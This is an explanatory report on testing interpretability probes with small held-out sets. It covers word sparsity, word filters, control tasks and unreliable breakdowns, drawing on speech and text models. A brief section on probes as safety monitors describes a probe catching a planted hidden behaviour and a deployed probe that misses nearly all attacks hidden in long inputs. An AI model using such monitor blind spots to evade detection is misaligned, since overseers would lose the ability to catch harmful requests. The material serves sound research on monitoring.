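# Checking interpretability probes on small held-out test sets: sparse data, word filters and unreliable breakdowns

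## What is a probe, and what does held-out testing show about it?

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of an input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a neural network's internal states. If the probe predicts correctly on data that was not used to build it, the property can be read from those states. Probing is one of the older methods of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 studies of what language models represent about language. In 74% of them, researchers trained classifiers on internal states, and they probed part of speech more than any other property.

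### Representations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every vector using the vectors around it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation at that layer. The word "walk" therefore has different representations in "a long walk" and "they walk home", and both change from layer to layer.

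Anyone probing a network has to choose which of these vectors to use. BERT Base, an early model, has 12 layers, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B has 32. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained separate probes on every layer of 25 models. When a model split a word into fragments, they used the last fragment's vector. For whole sentences, researchers often use the vector of the final punctuation mark, because by then the network has processed everything before it.

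### Building a noun–verb probe

The researcher starts with a corpus in which people have marked the part of speech of every word. The researcher runs each sentence through the network without changing its weights and saves the vector for every noun and verb at one layer, for example layer 6, then labels each vector 1 for a noun or 0 for a verb.

Next comes the classifier. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector *h* by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability:

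p(noun) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and fitting gave w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. A word with h = (2, −1) would get 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ turns into a 0.82 probability of "noun", so the probe predicts "noun". A word with h = (0.2, 1) would get −0.2, which σ turns into 0.45, so the probe predicts "verb". Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that give the correct labels the highest probabilities across the training items, usually with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

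For an even simpler probe, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as the weights. A probe can also have hidden layers of its own, but a flexible probe may learn to compute the property from loosely related information, which makes a high score harder to interpret. Simpler probes are often nearly as accurate. When Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%.

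The last step is to run the finished probe on new items and compare its predictions with the labels. In a typical setup, Li and Kim fitted a probe on a random 1,600 of 2,000 sentences and scored it on the remaining 400, repeating this for 100 random draws. They also fitted probes on shuffled labels to measure the score when there is nothing to learn. They counted a probe as successful only if its average accuracy was significantly above the shuffled version's and at least 5% higher.

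### Counting words

The meaning of "400 test items" depends on what counts as an item. The sentence "the dog walked and the cat walked" has seven occurrences of words but five word types, because "the" and "walked" each appear twice. Linguists call an occurrence a token, but this report uses "token" only for the units of a model's vocabulary. A lemma is the dictionary form that groups related types, so "walk", "walks" and "walked" all belong to the lemma "walk". A test set with 400 occurrences might contain 150 types and 110 lemmas. If the network gives similar vectors to the same word wherever it appears, those 400 occurrences provide much less evidence than 400 independent items would.

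Researchers often break results down by category, such as nouns and verbs, or singular and plural. Each subgroup is a cell, and crossing categories makes the cells smaller. A test set of 200 words might have 120 singular common nouns and 2 plural proper nouns. A probe with 95% overall accuracy makes ten errors, so it could get both plural proper nouns wrong and no one could tell from the total. Errors do tend to collect in small cells. Li and Subramani's probes for inflection (the grammatical form of a word, such as plural or past tense) stayed near 90–100% accuracy in English at every layer, but most of their mistakes were in rare categories, especially comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms.

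### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items the probe gets right. On a test set of eight nouns and two verbs, a probe that labels all the nouns and one of the verbs correctly has an accuracy of 9/10, or 90%. This is less impressive than it looks, because answering "noun" every time would give 80%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy within each class. The probe above gets (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%, and always answering "noun" gets 50%, the same as guessing. In small samples, however, the balanced score can depend heavily on a few examples. Here, two verbs determine half of it, so the result on one verb changes the score by 25 points.

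Plain accuracy is still informative when compared with a suitable baseline. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from the opening of a sentence whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. The probe's accuracy was about 0.93. Always choosing the more common answer would have given 0.669, and a baseline that used only the last word before the verb gave 0.847. The probe therefore beat the last-word baseline by only about 8 percentage points.

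AUROC uses the probe's scores instead of its yes-or-no answers. It is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose a probe for nouns gives three nouns scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two verbs scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The noun scores higher in five of the six noun–verb pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same scores give an accuracy of 3/5. The two numbers differ because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks the items, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off.

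### Three things a test set can be held out from

Researchers normally divide the data into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set and use the validation set (or development set) to choose everything else, such as the layer, the cut-off and the strength of the penalty on large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for instance, tunes its probe's penalty on the development set. Once those choices are final, researchers measure the result on the test set.

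"Held out" usually means only that the test items were not in the training set. A test needs at least this separation, because a probe with enough weights can fit its training items almost regardless of what the representations contain.

A stricter standard is that the test items also played no part in choosing the layer and settings. Hewitt and Liang report accuracies on the development set of their corpus. They did not fit the probe's weights to those sentences, but they used the loss on them to decide when to halve the learning rate and when to stop training. The harm is probably slight with a big development set and so few decisions, but it can be larger with a small set. Suppose a probe on any of 24 layers would get 80% of words right in the long run, and the test set has 20 words. If the layers' errors were independent, the chance that at least one layer got 19 or 20 right would be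 about four in five. If a researcher then reported the score of the "best layer", the amount above 80% would be due to luck. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is not zero.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind paper on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on the validation data, and reported that version's test error. The version that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they had kept, but picking it would have meant reporting a lower error than the probe could be expected to achieve in use. For some of the paper's curves for combining a probe with a larger classifier, they swept cut-offs and plotted the results on test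 data. They thought this was harmless because they were varying only one parameter. That is a fair argument, but these curves are not held out in the strict sense.

Even if a sentence was not used to train the probe or guide the researcher's choices, the network itself may have learned from it in pretraining, or from thousands of sentences with the same words. The models in Li and Subramani's study were pretrained on between 200 million and 18 trillion tokens. At the upper end, hardly any ordinary English word can be new to the network, and the pretraining data may well include public test corpora.

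Testing a probe on words that it never trained on, but the network did, can show that part of speech can be read from the network's vectors for those words. It can't show that the network would represent an unfamiliar word in the same way. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a study of word learning in language models, gives an example. The models had learned to associate nouns with shapes, and a probe had to recover the right shape out of ten. The researchers split 80 items into three parts and tested each part with a probe fitted on the other two. Accuracy reached 99.2%, against 11.5% for shuffled labels. But every noun in those 80 items came from the models' own training, and on new nouns the models' predictions stayed at chance.

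The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Invented words such as "blicket" can be absent from a network's pretraining text, but if the researcher uses all of them to fit the probe, none are left for testing it.

### Decodable does not mean used

A good score on properly held-out items shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a rule simple enough for the probe to learn can recover the property from the representations of new items like those in the test set. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, list this as a proper use of probing, along with comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses for further experiments. They also warn against concluding from a low score that the property is absent, because the probe may just have been too simple to find it.

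The score doesn't show whether the network uses the information. The vector may carry information from earlier layers that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned something correlated with the label, such as word frequency, or memorised which words are nouns. Comparisons with randomised networks help with some of these problems, but they can't show that the network uses the information.

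Wang and colleagues describe a case in which models' behaviour changed while decodability stayed about the same. They followed two models in the Pythia family through training and measured how closely the models' predictions matched plain word-fragment frequencies, which ignore context. The match was closest very early, at step 256 of 143,000 for the smaller model and step 128 for the larger. After that the predictions moved away from simple frequency, but probes could still read frequency from the vectors about as well as before. The later models may still have used frequency to make better predictions, but the change in their behaviour could not have been detected from the probe's score alone.

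To test for use, one has to interfere with the network. In amnesic probing, the researcher deletes the component of each vector that lies along the probe's weights and checks whether the network's behaviour changes:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

For the toy word above, with h = (2, −1) and w = (1.5, 0.5), both h · w and ‖w‖² equal 2.5, so the deletion leaves (0.5, −1.5). The product of this vector with *w* is zero, as it is for every word after the same deletion, so the probe can no longer distinguish between them. If the network then starts making grammatical mistakes with nouns and verbs, the deleted information probably mattered, although the deletion can also damage other properties that share the direction. If nothing happens, the result is ambiguous, because the same information may be stored elsewhere in the network.

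What the researcher measures after intervening also matters. Li and Subramani pushed vectors from one inflection towards another and found that this reliably flipped their own classifier's answer. They acknowledge that this result is about the classifier, and they did not measure what the models wrote afterwards.

### Probes as safety monitors

For some purposes, decodability is enough. A monitor only has to flag signs of trouble in a model when they occur, whether or not the signal it reads causes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite such a probe, which detected a deliberately planted hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Demand for such monitors is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their work internally.

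Judging a probe then depends mostly on held-out testing and on breaking down the results by type of input. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Their plain linear probe missed 13.69% of short attack requests in the test data, but 99.13% of attacks buried in very long inputs, which were absent from its training data. A single average over all attacks would have hidden the probe's near-total failure on long inputs.

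Even in this work, some categories seem to contain few examples. The false-alarm rates for harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1.64%, as they would be if there were 61 conversations. In that case, one probe's rate of 1.64% is one false alarm and another's rate of 6.56% is four, so the fourfold difference is only three conversations.

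## Why does a small test set run out of usable words?

A test set can contain tens of thousands of words and still have almost none that suit a particular analysis. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, a study of how a speech model represents the endings of English plurals and verbs. They did most of their analysis on about 100 hours of speech and used another 5 hours as a held-out check. Only one regular plural noun, "hearts", met their selection rules and occurred at least five times in those 5 hours.

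### The speech model and the word probe

The model was Wav2Vec2 Base ("Wav2Vec"), a network that learned from 960 hours of speech without transcripts. It divides audio into 20-millisecond frames and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each frame at each of its 12 layers. The speech came from LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobook recordings.

The researchers' "word probe" has no grammatical labels to predict, unlike a noun–verb probe. It is a linear map that turns a frame's 768 numbers, *x*, into 32 numbers, *z*:

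z = Wx

To fit the weights *W*, they compared each frame with one from another occurrence of the same word and one from a different word, and minimised this loss:

loss = max(0, m + d(same) − d(different))

Here d(same) and d(different) are the cosine distances to the two other frames, and *m* is a margin. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors. If *m* is 0.2, a frame at a distance of 0.3 from the same word and 0.6 from the different word adds nothing to the loss. If the different word is only 0.4 away, the frame adds 0.1. Fitting therefore pulls occurrences of the same word together and pushes different words apart. The new vectors should keep what helps distinguish words and lose much of the rest, such as the speaker's identity.

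Gauthier and colleagues fitted one probe per layer on train-clean-100, a LibriSpeech subset with 100 hours of speech. They then averaged the frames within each word to get one vector per occurrence. They did the same with the original Wav2Vec vectors to see what the word probe had changed.

### An analogy test for word endings

English plurals and third-person verbs take the same ending, which has three pronunciations. It is [z] after most voiced sounds ("daughters", "gives"), [s] after most voiceless ones ("lips", "exists") and [ɪz] after hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh" ("cheeses", "pleases"). The researchers wanted to know whether the model represents the ending the same way in nouns and verbs, and across the three pronunciations.

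They used analogies such as shirt : shirts :: cheese : ?. The method takes the difference between the vectors for "shirts" and "shirt" and adds it to the vector for "cheese":

predicted vector = shirts − shirt + cheese

If word vectors had only two numbers, and "shirt" were (1, 2), "shirts" (1.5, 3) and "cheese" (4, 1), the predicted vector for "cheeses" would be (4.5, 2), which is "cheese" plus the difference between "shirts" and "shirt". The actual vector for "cheeses" should be close to this if the plural ending always shifts a vector by about the same amount.

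To score an analogy, the researchers repeated it with random occurrences of the three words. They then ranked all 334,008 word occurrences in the analysis by their average distance from the predictions, nearest first, and recorded the rank of "cheeses", where 0 is the best. To estimate the chance level, they replaced shirt/shirts with a random pair of words, which gave an average rank of 94,306. This is better than the middle of the list, about 167,000, presumably because "cheese" is already fairly close to "cheeses".

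### The main results

The researchers ran the test on 753 nouns and 52 verbs. Both sets of vectors did far better than chance at every layer, and layer 8 was the best. They also tried "false friends", pairs such as though/those and beside/besides, which sound like a word with and without the ending but have no such grammatical relationship. These were the average ranks at layer 8:

| Analogies with | Wav2Vec | Word probe |
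|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 6.7 | 1 |
| Third-person verbs | 37 | 7.9 |
| False plurals | 76 | 8.4 |
| False verb forms | 66 | 8.7 |

Using a noun pair to predict a verb, or the reverse, worsened the word probe's rank by an average of 7.1 places and Wav2Vec's by 34.7. Verbs were harder to predict than nouns in both cases. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to verbs having more forms, because a common error was to predict "pleasing" instead of "pleases".

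The pronunciation of the ending also mattered much more for Wav2Vec than for the word probe. From exist/exists, Wav2Vec predicted "lips", which has the same [s], almost as well as the word probe, but it was much worse at predicting "daughters", which ends in [z]. The word probe's ranks were fairly stable across the three endings, though somewhat worse when the analogy started from a plural in [ɪz] or had to predict a verb in [z].

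In a last test, the model had to choose between two words that both add a sound to the same base, such as "bays" and "base" for "bay". Only "bays" follows the English rule, since it has [z] after a voiced sound. For most of the 35 sets of words, the word probe's prediction was always closer to the rule-following word. The researchers concluded that the word probe's vectors depend only weakly on grammar and reflect a regular sound pattern shared by plurals, verbs and some unrelated words.

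### Thirty-six cells

The data becomes sparse in the breakdown by ending. Two inflections with three pronunciations each make six categories. An analogy can start from any category and predict any category, so the full breakdown has 6 × 6 = 36 cells.

Some of these cells were small even in the 100 hours. By the pronunciation rules above, 38 of the 52 verbs on the researchers' published list take [z], 12 take [s] and two, "arise" and "possess", take [ɪz]. The cell for predicting one [ɪz] verb from another therefore rests on two analogies, one predicting "possesses" from arise/arises and the other the reverse. Each analogy can use many occurrences of the words, but the cell still covers only two verbs.

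Both Wav2Vec and the word probe had trained on the 100 hours, so the researchers repeated their analysis on test-clean, a LibriSpeech subset they had not used for training or choosing settings. If "hearts" were the only plural, at least 21 of the 36 cells would be empty. The 20 cells that involve a plural in [z] or [ɪz] would be empty because "hearts" ends in [s], and so would the cell for predicting one [s] plural from another, because it needs two nouns. The published held-out breakdown does have empty cells, but the researchers also ran significance tests comparing nouns with verbs on the held-out data. Those tests would make little sense with a single noun, so the researchers presumably used a lower threshold there.

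### How many words are in five hours?

In *Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 20 male and 20 female readers for the test-clean set and used about eight minutes of speech from each, for a total of 5.4 hours. The train-clean-100 set has 100.6 hours of speech from 251 other readers.

According to *A Calculus-Based Framework for Determining Vocabulary Size in End-to-End ASR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, the 100-hour set has 990,093 word occurrences and 33,798 word types. At the same speaking rate, test-clean should have about 53,000 occurrences.

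That is plenty for measuring the overall error rate of speech recognisers, which is what LibriSpeech was built for. *Quantizing Whisper* (Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal, 2025), for example, compared compressed versions of the speech recogniser Whisper on test-clean. The original had a word error rate of 3.48% and the best compressed version 3.41%, or roughly 1,840 and 1,810 errors. Every word in the test set contributes to these rates, but an analysis of plural nouns ending in [ɪz] can use only a tiny fraction of those words.

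### Most word types are rare

In the 100-hour set, a word type occurs 29 times on average, but this average is misleading because a few words account for most of the text. Zipf's law describes the pattern approximately: a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If *r* is the word's position in a list from most to least common, then

count(r) ≈ C / r

For the counts of all 33,798 word types to add up to 990,093, *C* has to be about 90,000. The 900th most common word then occurs about 100 times, the 4,500th about 20 times and the 18,000th about 5 times. Fewer than 3% of the word types would occur 100 times or more, and the typical word would occur only about five times. The law is rough, especially for the most common and rarest words, but it is good enough to show the scale of the problem.

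Adding speech mostly adds repetitions of common words. *On the Choice of Modeling Unit for Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition* (2019) reports that LibriSpeech's training data has 34,000 word types at 100 hours, 66,000 at 460 and 89,000 at 960. Nearly ten times as much speech therefore has only 2.6 times as many word types. Even so, 2.4% of the words in test-clean don't occur in the 100-hour set.

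Less common words are scarce in small test sets. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) found 339 words in test-clean that were outside the most common 10% in its training data and occurred in at least two recordings.

### The odds of reaching five occurrences

Test-clean is roughly a twentieth the size of the 100-hour set. A word that occurs 100 times in the large set therefore has an expected count of 5 in the small one. The actual count may be higher or lower. If occurrences are independent of one another, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* occurrences with an expected count of λ is

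P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The chance of at least five occurrences is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. For λ = 5 that sum is 0.44, so the word has a 0.56 chance of passing. For a word with 20 occurrences in the large set, λ is 1 and the chance is about 0.004.

| Occurrences in 100 hours | Expected in 5 hours | Chance of at least 2 | Chance of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | over 0.99 | 0.97 |
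| 100 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.000007 |

A word's chance of passing the filter falls much faster than its frequency. A word with 20 occurrences is a fifth as common as one with 100 but about 150 times less likely to pass. This is why researchers may have hundreds of usable words in the large set and hardly any in the small one. If all 753 nouns in the study had plurals that occurred 15 times in the 100 hours, we would expect 0.8 of those plurals to occur at least five times in the small set.

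An analogy also needs both forms of a word. Suppose a singular occurs 100 times in the large set and its plural 50 times. If the two counts are independent, the chance that both forms pass is 0.56 × 0.11 ≈ 0.06. A cell that starts and ends in the same category needs two such pairs. With ten candidate pairs like this one, the chance that at least two pass is about 12%.

### Words cluster by book

The Poisson calculation assumes that a word is equally likely to appear anywhere, which isn't true of books. The study's list of frequent nouns includes "buccaneer", "martian", "musketeer" and "muskrat". These aren't among the most common nouns in English, so they probably made the list because a few books in LibriSpeech use them many times.

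Clustering can raise or lower a word's chance of reaching five occurrences in the test set. Suppose a word occurs 100 times in the large set, all from 5 of the 251 readers, with 20 occurrences each. Test-clean has 40 readers with about a third as much speech each, so a reader whose book features the word would say it about 6 times. The expected total is still about 5, but there is a 45% chance that no test reader has such a book, and the chance of reaching five occurrences falls from 56% to about 46%.

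For a rarer word, the effect is reversed. If 20 occurrences all come from one reader, the chance of at least five in test-clean rises from 0.004 to about 0.12. The expected total is still about 1, but the occurrences tend to appear together or not at all. Some rare words will therefore pass the threshold because of which books happened to be in the test set. Their five or six occurrences will usually come from one reader and one story, so they show much less about how the model represents the word in general than the same number from different readers would.

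The arithmetic still doesn't explain why "hearts" was the only plural left. A word that makes up about one in every 10,600 words would be expected to appear five times in test-clean, and plurals such as "years" and "days" are normally more common than that in English prose. "Year" and "day" are on the study's list of nouns. Perhaps the analysis used only part of the recordings, since the 334,008 occurrences in the main ranking are about a third of the words in the 100-hour set. Other selection rules may also have removed common plurals.

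### What word filters are for

A word filter is a rule for choosing which word types to include in an analysis. There is a good reason for each of the common filters, but they all remove words, and a small test set has few to begin with.

#### Minimum counts

No two spoken occurrences of "hearts" sound exactly alike, and a text model's vector for a word changes with the sentence around it. Averaging over several occurrences removes some of this variation, so researchers often require each word to occur a minimum number of times.

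The list of words that pass a frequency filter depends heavily on the size of the corpus. *Homophone Reveals the Truth* (2022) re-examines Speech2Vec, a method for learning word vectors from speech, whose developers said they trained on 500 hours of LibriSpeech. About 1,600 words in the vocabulary they released don't occur in those 500 hours, and 10,000 occur fewer than five times. Applying a frequency filter to the whole of LibriSpeech gave exactly the released vocabulary, which showed that the vectors came from the full corpus.

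Some researchers filter words by frequency rank instead. *Towards Unsupervised Speech Recognition Without Pronunciation Models* (2024) kept only the 1,024 most frequent words in part of LibriSpeech, cutting them out of the recordings and joining them together. The aim was to simplify a hard learning problem, and later experiments used 2,048 and 4,096 words. A rank filter guarantees a fixed number of words, but doesn't control how many are plurals or verbs.

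#### Unambiguous part of speech

The plural of most English nouns can also be a verb. "Stacks" can mean several piles or what someone does with boxes. Gauthier and colleagues wanted to compare nouns with verbs, so they needed words that were clearly one or the other. They labeled every word in the corpus with an automatic tagger, kept nouns that never occurred as verbs and verbs that never occurred as nouns, and then removed doubtful cases by hand.

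This affected verbs much more than nouns, and is probably the main reason the list has 753 nouns and only 52 verbs. The list includes "belong", "exist" and "insist" but not "walk" or "run", so the results for verbs come from a rather unusual group.

A rule that allows no exceptions is also more likely to exclude common words than rare ones. If the tagger wrongly labels a noun as a verb once in 200 occurrences, a noun that occurs 20 times has a 90% chance of passing, but one that occurs 1,000 times has less than a 1% chance. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a less strict rule in *Learning to Read Out*, which studies whether categories of meaning, such as animals, can be read from the weights a language model uses to choose its next token. They assigned a word to a category if at least 60% of its dictionary senses belonged there. This keeps more words, but some of them fit their category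 only partly.

#### No homophones

"Patients" sounds like "patience", and "knows" sounds like "nose". A speech model gets only the sound, so if an analogy predicts a vector near "patients", it's unclear which word the model has represented. Gauthier and colleagues removed such pairs. The same study on a text model could keep these words because their spellings differ, so speech researchers have fewer usable words.

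#### Occurring in both classes

Sometimes a researcher needs the ambiguous words. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, asked whether a language model represents "walk" as a verb by combining something general about "walk" with something general about verbs, or also stores something specific to "walk" as a verb. They could answer this only with words that occur as both nouns and verbs.

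To qualify, a word type had to occur at least ten times in each class. Only 78 did, even though the corpus, six collections of English text with 706,323 word occurrences, is about 13 times the size of test-clean. In a similar comparison of nouns as subjects and objects, 49 qualified.

A word qualifies only if its rarer use occurs often enough, so a word with 500 occurrences as a noun and 9 as a verb fails. Houghton and colleagues also treated "walk" and "walking" as separate items, and each had to qualify separately. Pooling all forms of a lemma could have given them more data per item, but the nouns and verbs might then have differed in spelling, and the model could have told them apart before using any context.

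#### Minimum category size

Other filters remove whole categories instead of single words. He et al. started with the 45 categories of WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. A word had to be a single token in the model's vocabulary, among other conditions, and they probed a category only if at least 20 tokens were left. Ten categories had too few, including verbs of perception (16 tokens, the most of the ten), verbs of emotion (12), nouns for motives (3) and verbs about weather (1).

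The researchers reported that all 35 remaining categories became readable early in training, but this result covers only the categories with enough tokens. Six of the ten missing categories were for verbs, so the breakdown describes verbs less completely than the total of 35 out of 45 suggests.

A minimum of 20 tokens per category can still leave few distinct test words. He and colleagues kept a third of each category for testing, so a category with 20 tokens would have about seven test items. Several tokens can also be versions of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog". One category met the minimum with 24 tokens from only 14 lemmas.

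Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, used a much stricter rule in a study of grammar in 36 languages. They dropped any grammatical value, such as "future" for tense, that had fewer than 100 word types in the training, validation or test set, because they might not be able to model or evaluate it accurately. The smallest set therefore limited which values they could study, however much training data there was.

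Their rule removed the Spanish future tense because future forms were too rare in the texts, though more text would eventually supply 100 of them. It also removed definiteness (the difference between "the" and "a") in Portuguese, which marks it only on articles. Portuguese has only a few articles, so no amount of text would supply 100 different ones.

Gauthier and colleagues ran into a similar limit in their test with "bays" and "base". In all 35 sets, the word that followed the rule ended in [z]. To balance the test, they would have needed words that follow the rule with [s] and rivals that break it with [z]. "Lips" follows the rule, but its rival would have to be "lipz" with a real [z] sound, and English doesn't allow that combination. More recordings help with an empty cell only if the corpus is too small, so it is worth checking first whether the language has any such words.

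### Choosing a threshold

A researcher who is short of words can lower the minimum count. The disadvantage is noisier averages. If single occurrences of a word vary with standard deviation σ and are independent, the average of *n* occurrences has a standard error of σ/√n. Zipf's law and the Poisson distribution together give an estimate of how many word types would pass each threshold in a set the size of test-clean:

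| Minimum occurrences | Word types that pass (estimate) | Standard error for a word at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,200 | 0.71σ |
| 5 | 1,100 | 0.45σ |
| 10 | 500 | 0.32σ |
| 20 | 240 | 0.22σ |

These include words of every kind, even "the" and "of", before any other filter applies. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 removes more than half the words but reduces the error for the rarest remaining ones by only about 30%.

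Houghton and colleagues measured how such noise affects their own method. They created artificial data in which a combination of word and class, such as "walk" as a verb, had no effect of its own, so the correct share was zero. With ten observations per word and class, noise alone produced a share above 6.4% in one simulation out of twenty. That threshold fell to 3.1% with 24 observations and 0.8% with 100. These simulations included vectors of only eight numbers. With 24 observations and vectors as long as those in real models, the measured share was nearly always below 1%.

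In the real models' last layers, the share was between 4.5% and 25%. The median word occurred 15 to 19 times, depending on the class, so noise is unlikely to explain the result. Ten was a reasonable threshold for this study. A threshold of 100 would have made each word's vector much more precise but might have left almost no words to compare.

The threshold can be lower for an overall result than for a small cell in a breakdown. Averaging over hundreds of words cancels out most of the errors in their individual vectors, but averaging over two words may not. Researchers are usually tempted to lower the threshold because of small cells, where doing so is most harmful.

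A high threshold also changes which words the result applies to, though this is less visible. Gauthier and colleagues compared their selected nouns and verbs with all the nouns and verbs in the 100 hours and found that the selected ones were more frequent. They saw this as reassuring, because a model may represent rare words poorly. That is a fair defence if the question is how the model handles words it represents well, but it doesn't support a claim about English plurals in general, most of which are rare.

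Houghton and colleagues describe a long-standing theory in linguistics that people store frequent forms whole, even when they are regular, so a speaker might remember "hearts" as a unit but build "turnips" from "turnip" and an ending. If something similar is true of speech models, rare plurals are the best test of whether a model has learned a general rule, but requiring each word to appear a minimum number of times removes those plurals first.

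## Should the test words differ from the words the probe was trained on?

If a probe's training and test sets share words, the probe can score well by memorizing each word's label. New occurrences of those words are held out in the usual sense, but a high score on them doesn't show that the probe has learned anything about nouns or verbs in general. Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Excluding the shared words from the test set prevents the problem, but makes a small test set even smaller.

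### How a probe can memorise words

Suppose a probe trains on 50 occurrences of "table", all labelled as nouns. The network's vectors for those occurrences usually resemble one another more than they resemble the vectors for other words, so the probe can learn to label any vector close to them as a noun. It will then get the 51st occurrence right, even if the vectors encode the word's identity but no further information about its part of speech.

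A linear probe can do this too. On vectors of 768 numbers, it has 769 adjustable values (the weights and the constant), enough to fit almost any assignment of two labels to 769 vectors. If the labels are random, a perfect fit remains very likely until the number of vectors approaches 1,538, twice the number of adjustable values. Gauthier and colleagues' list has 805 words (753 nouns and 52 verbs). With one average vector per word, a linear probe could almost certainly fit "noun" and "verb" labels assigned by coin toss.

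Using separate recordings doesn't prevent this. When a probe is trained on the 100-hour set and tested on test-clean, the voices and books are new, but nearly all the words were in the training set.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation by training probes on random labels. They kept the sentences and ELMo's vectors but replaced the real part-of-speech tags. They assigned each word type one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. Every occurrence of the word kept that tag, so "table" might be an adverb throughout. The new labels had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

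They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

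All four probes score about the same on the real tags, but they differ greatly in how much they can memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a percentage point and control accuracy by 12 points. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It did not help the one-hidden-layer probe, whose selectivity with dropout was 4.1.

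A high control score shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it memorised the real tags, since a real pattern may be easier to learn than thousands of separate words.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored slightly higher because word identity is easier to read there. When they ran the same word vectors through untrained layers, which had learned nothing about how words combine, the linear probe still reached 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

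#### The ceiling on a control task

No probe can know the random label of a word it has never seen, so the best possible control score depends on how many test words appeared in training:

ceiling = s + (1 − s) × c

Here *s* is the share of test occurrences whose word type was in the training set, and *c* is the accuracy of guessing on the others. Suppose guessing gets 15% right. If 2.4% of the test words are new, as in test-clean, the ceiling is 0.976 + 0.024 × 0.15, or about 98%. It falls to 57.5% if half the words are new and to 15% if all of them are.

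Selectivity scores are not comparable between test sets that overlap to different degrees with the training words. Hewitt and Liang found that training a part-of-speech probe on fewer sentences raised its selectivity with little loss of accuracy. They take this as a sign that the real task needs fewer examples than memorisation does. Part of the rise must also come from the smaller training set containing fewer of the test words.

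If no test word was in the training set, memorising words doesn't help a probe on the test set. The control score therefore falls to chance for every probe, and selectivity gives no information beyond the real accuracy.

### Is memorisation a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not penalise it. They define the goal of probing as measuring how much information a vector *R* carries about a label *T*:

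I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left after seeing it. A probe's average loss gives an upper estimate of H(T | R), because a poor probe fails to use some of the information in the vector. The best probe gives the closest estimate, so the researchers recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex it is. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and their best probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the vectors carried roughly 3.38 bits about part of speech.

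They also object to control tasks themselves. Knowing a language takes a lot of memorisation, especially of words, and choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly. A control task is also unlike language because it gives each word one fixed label, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. The best solver is a look-up table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words.

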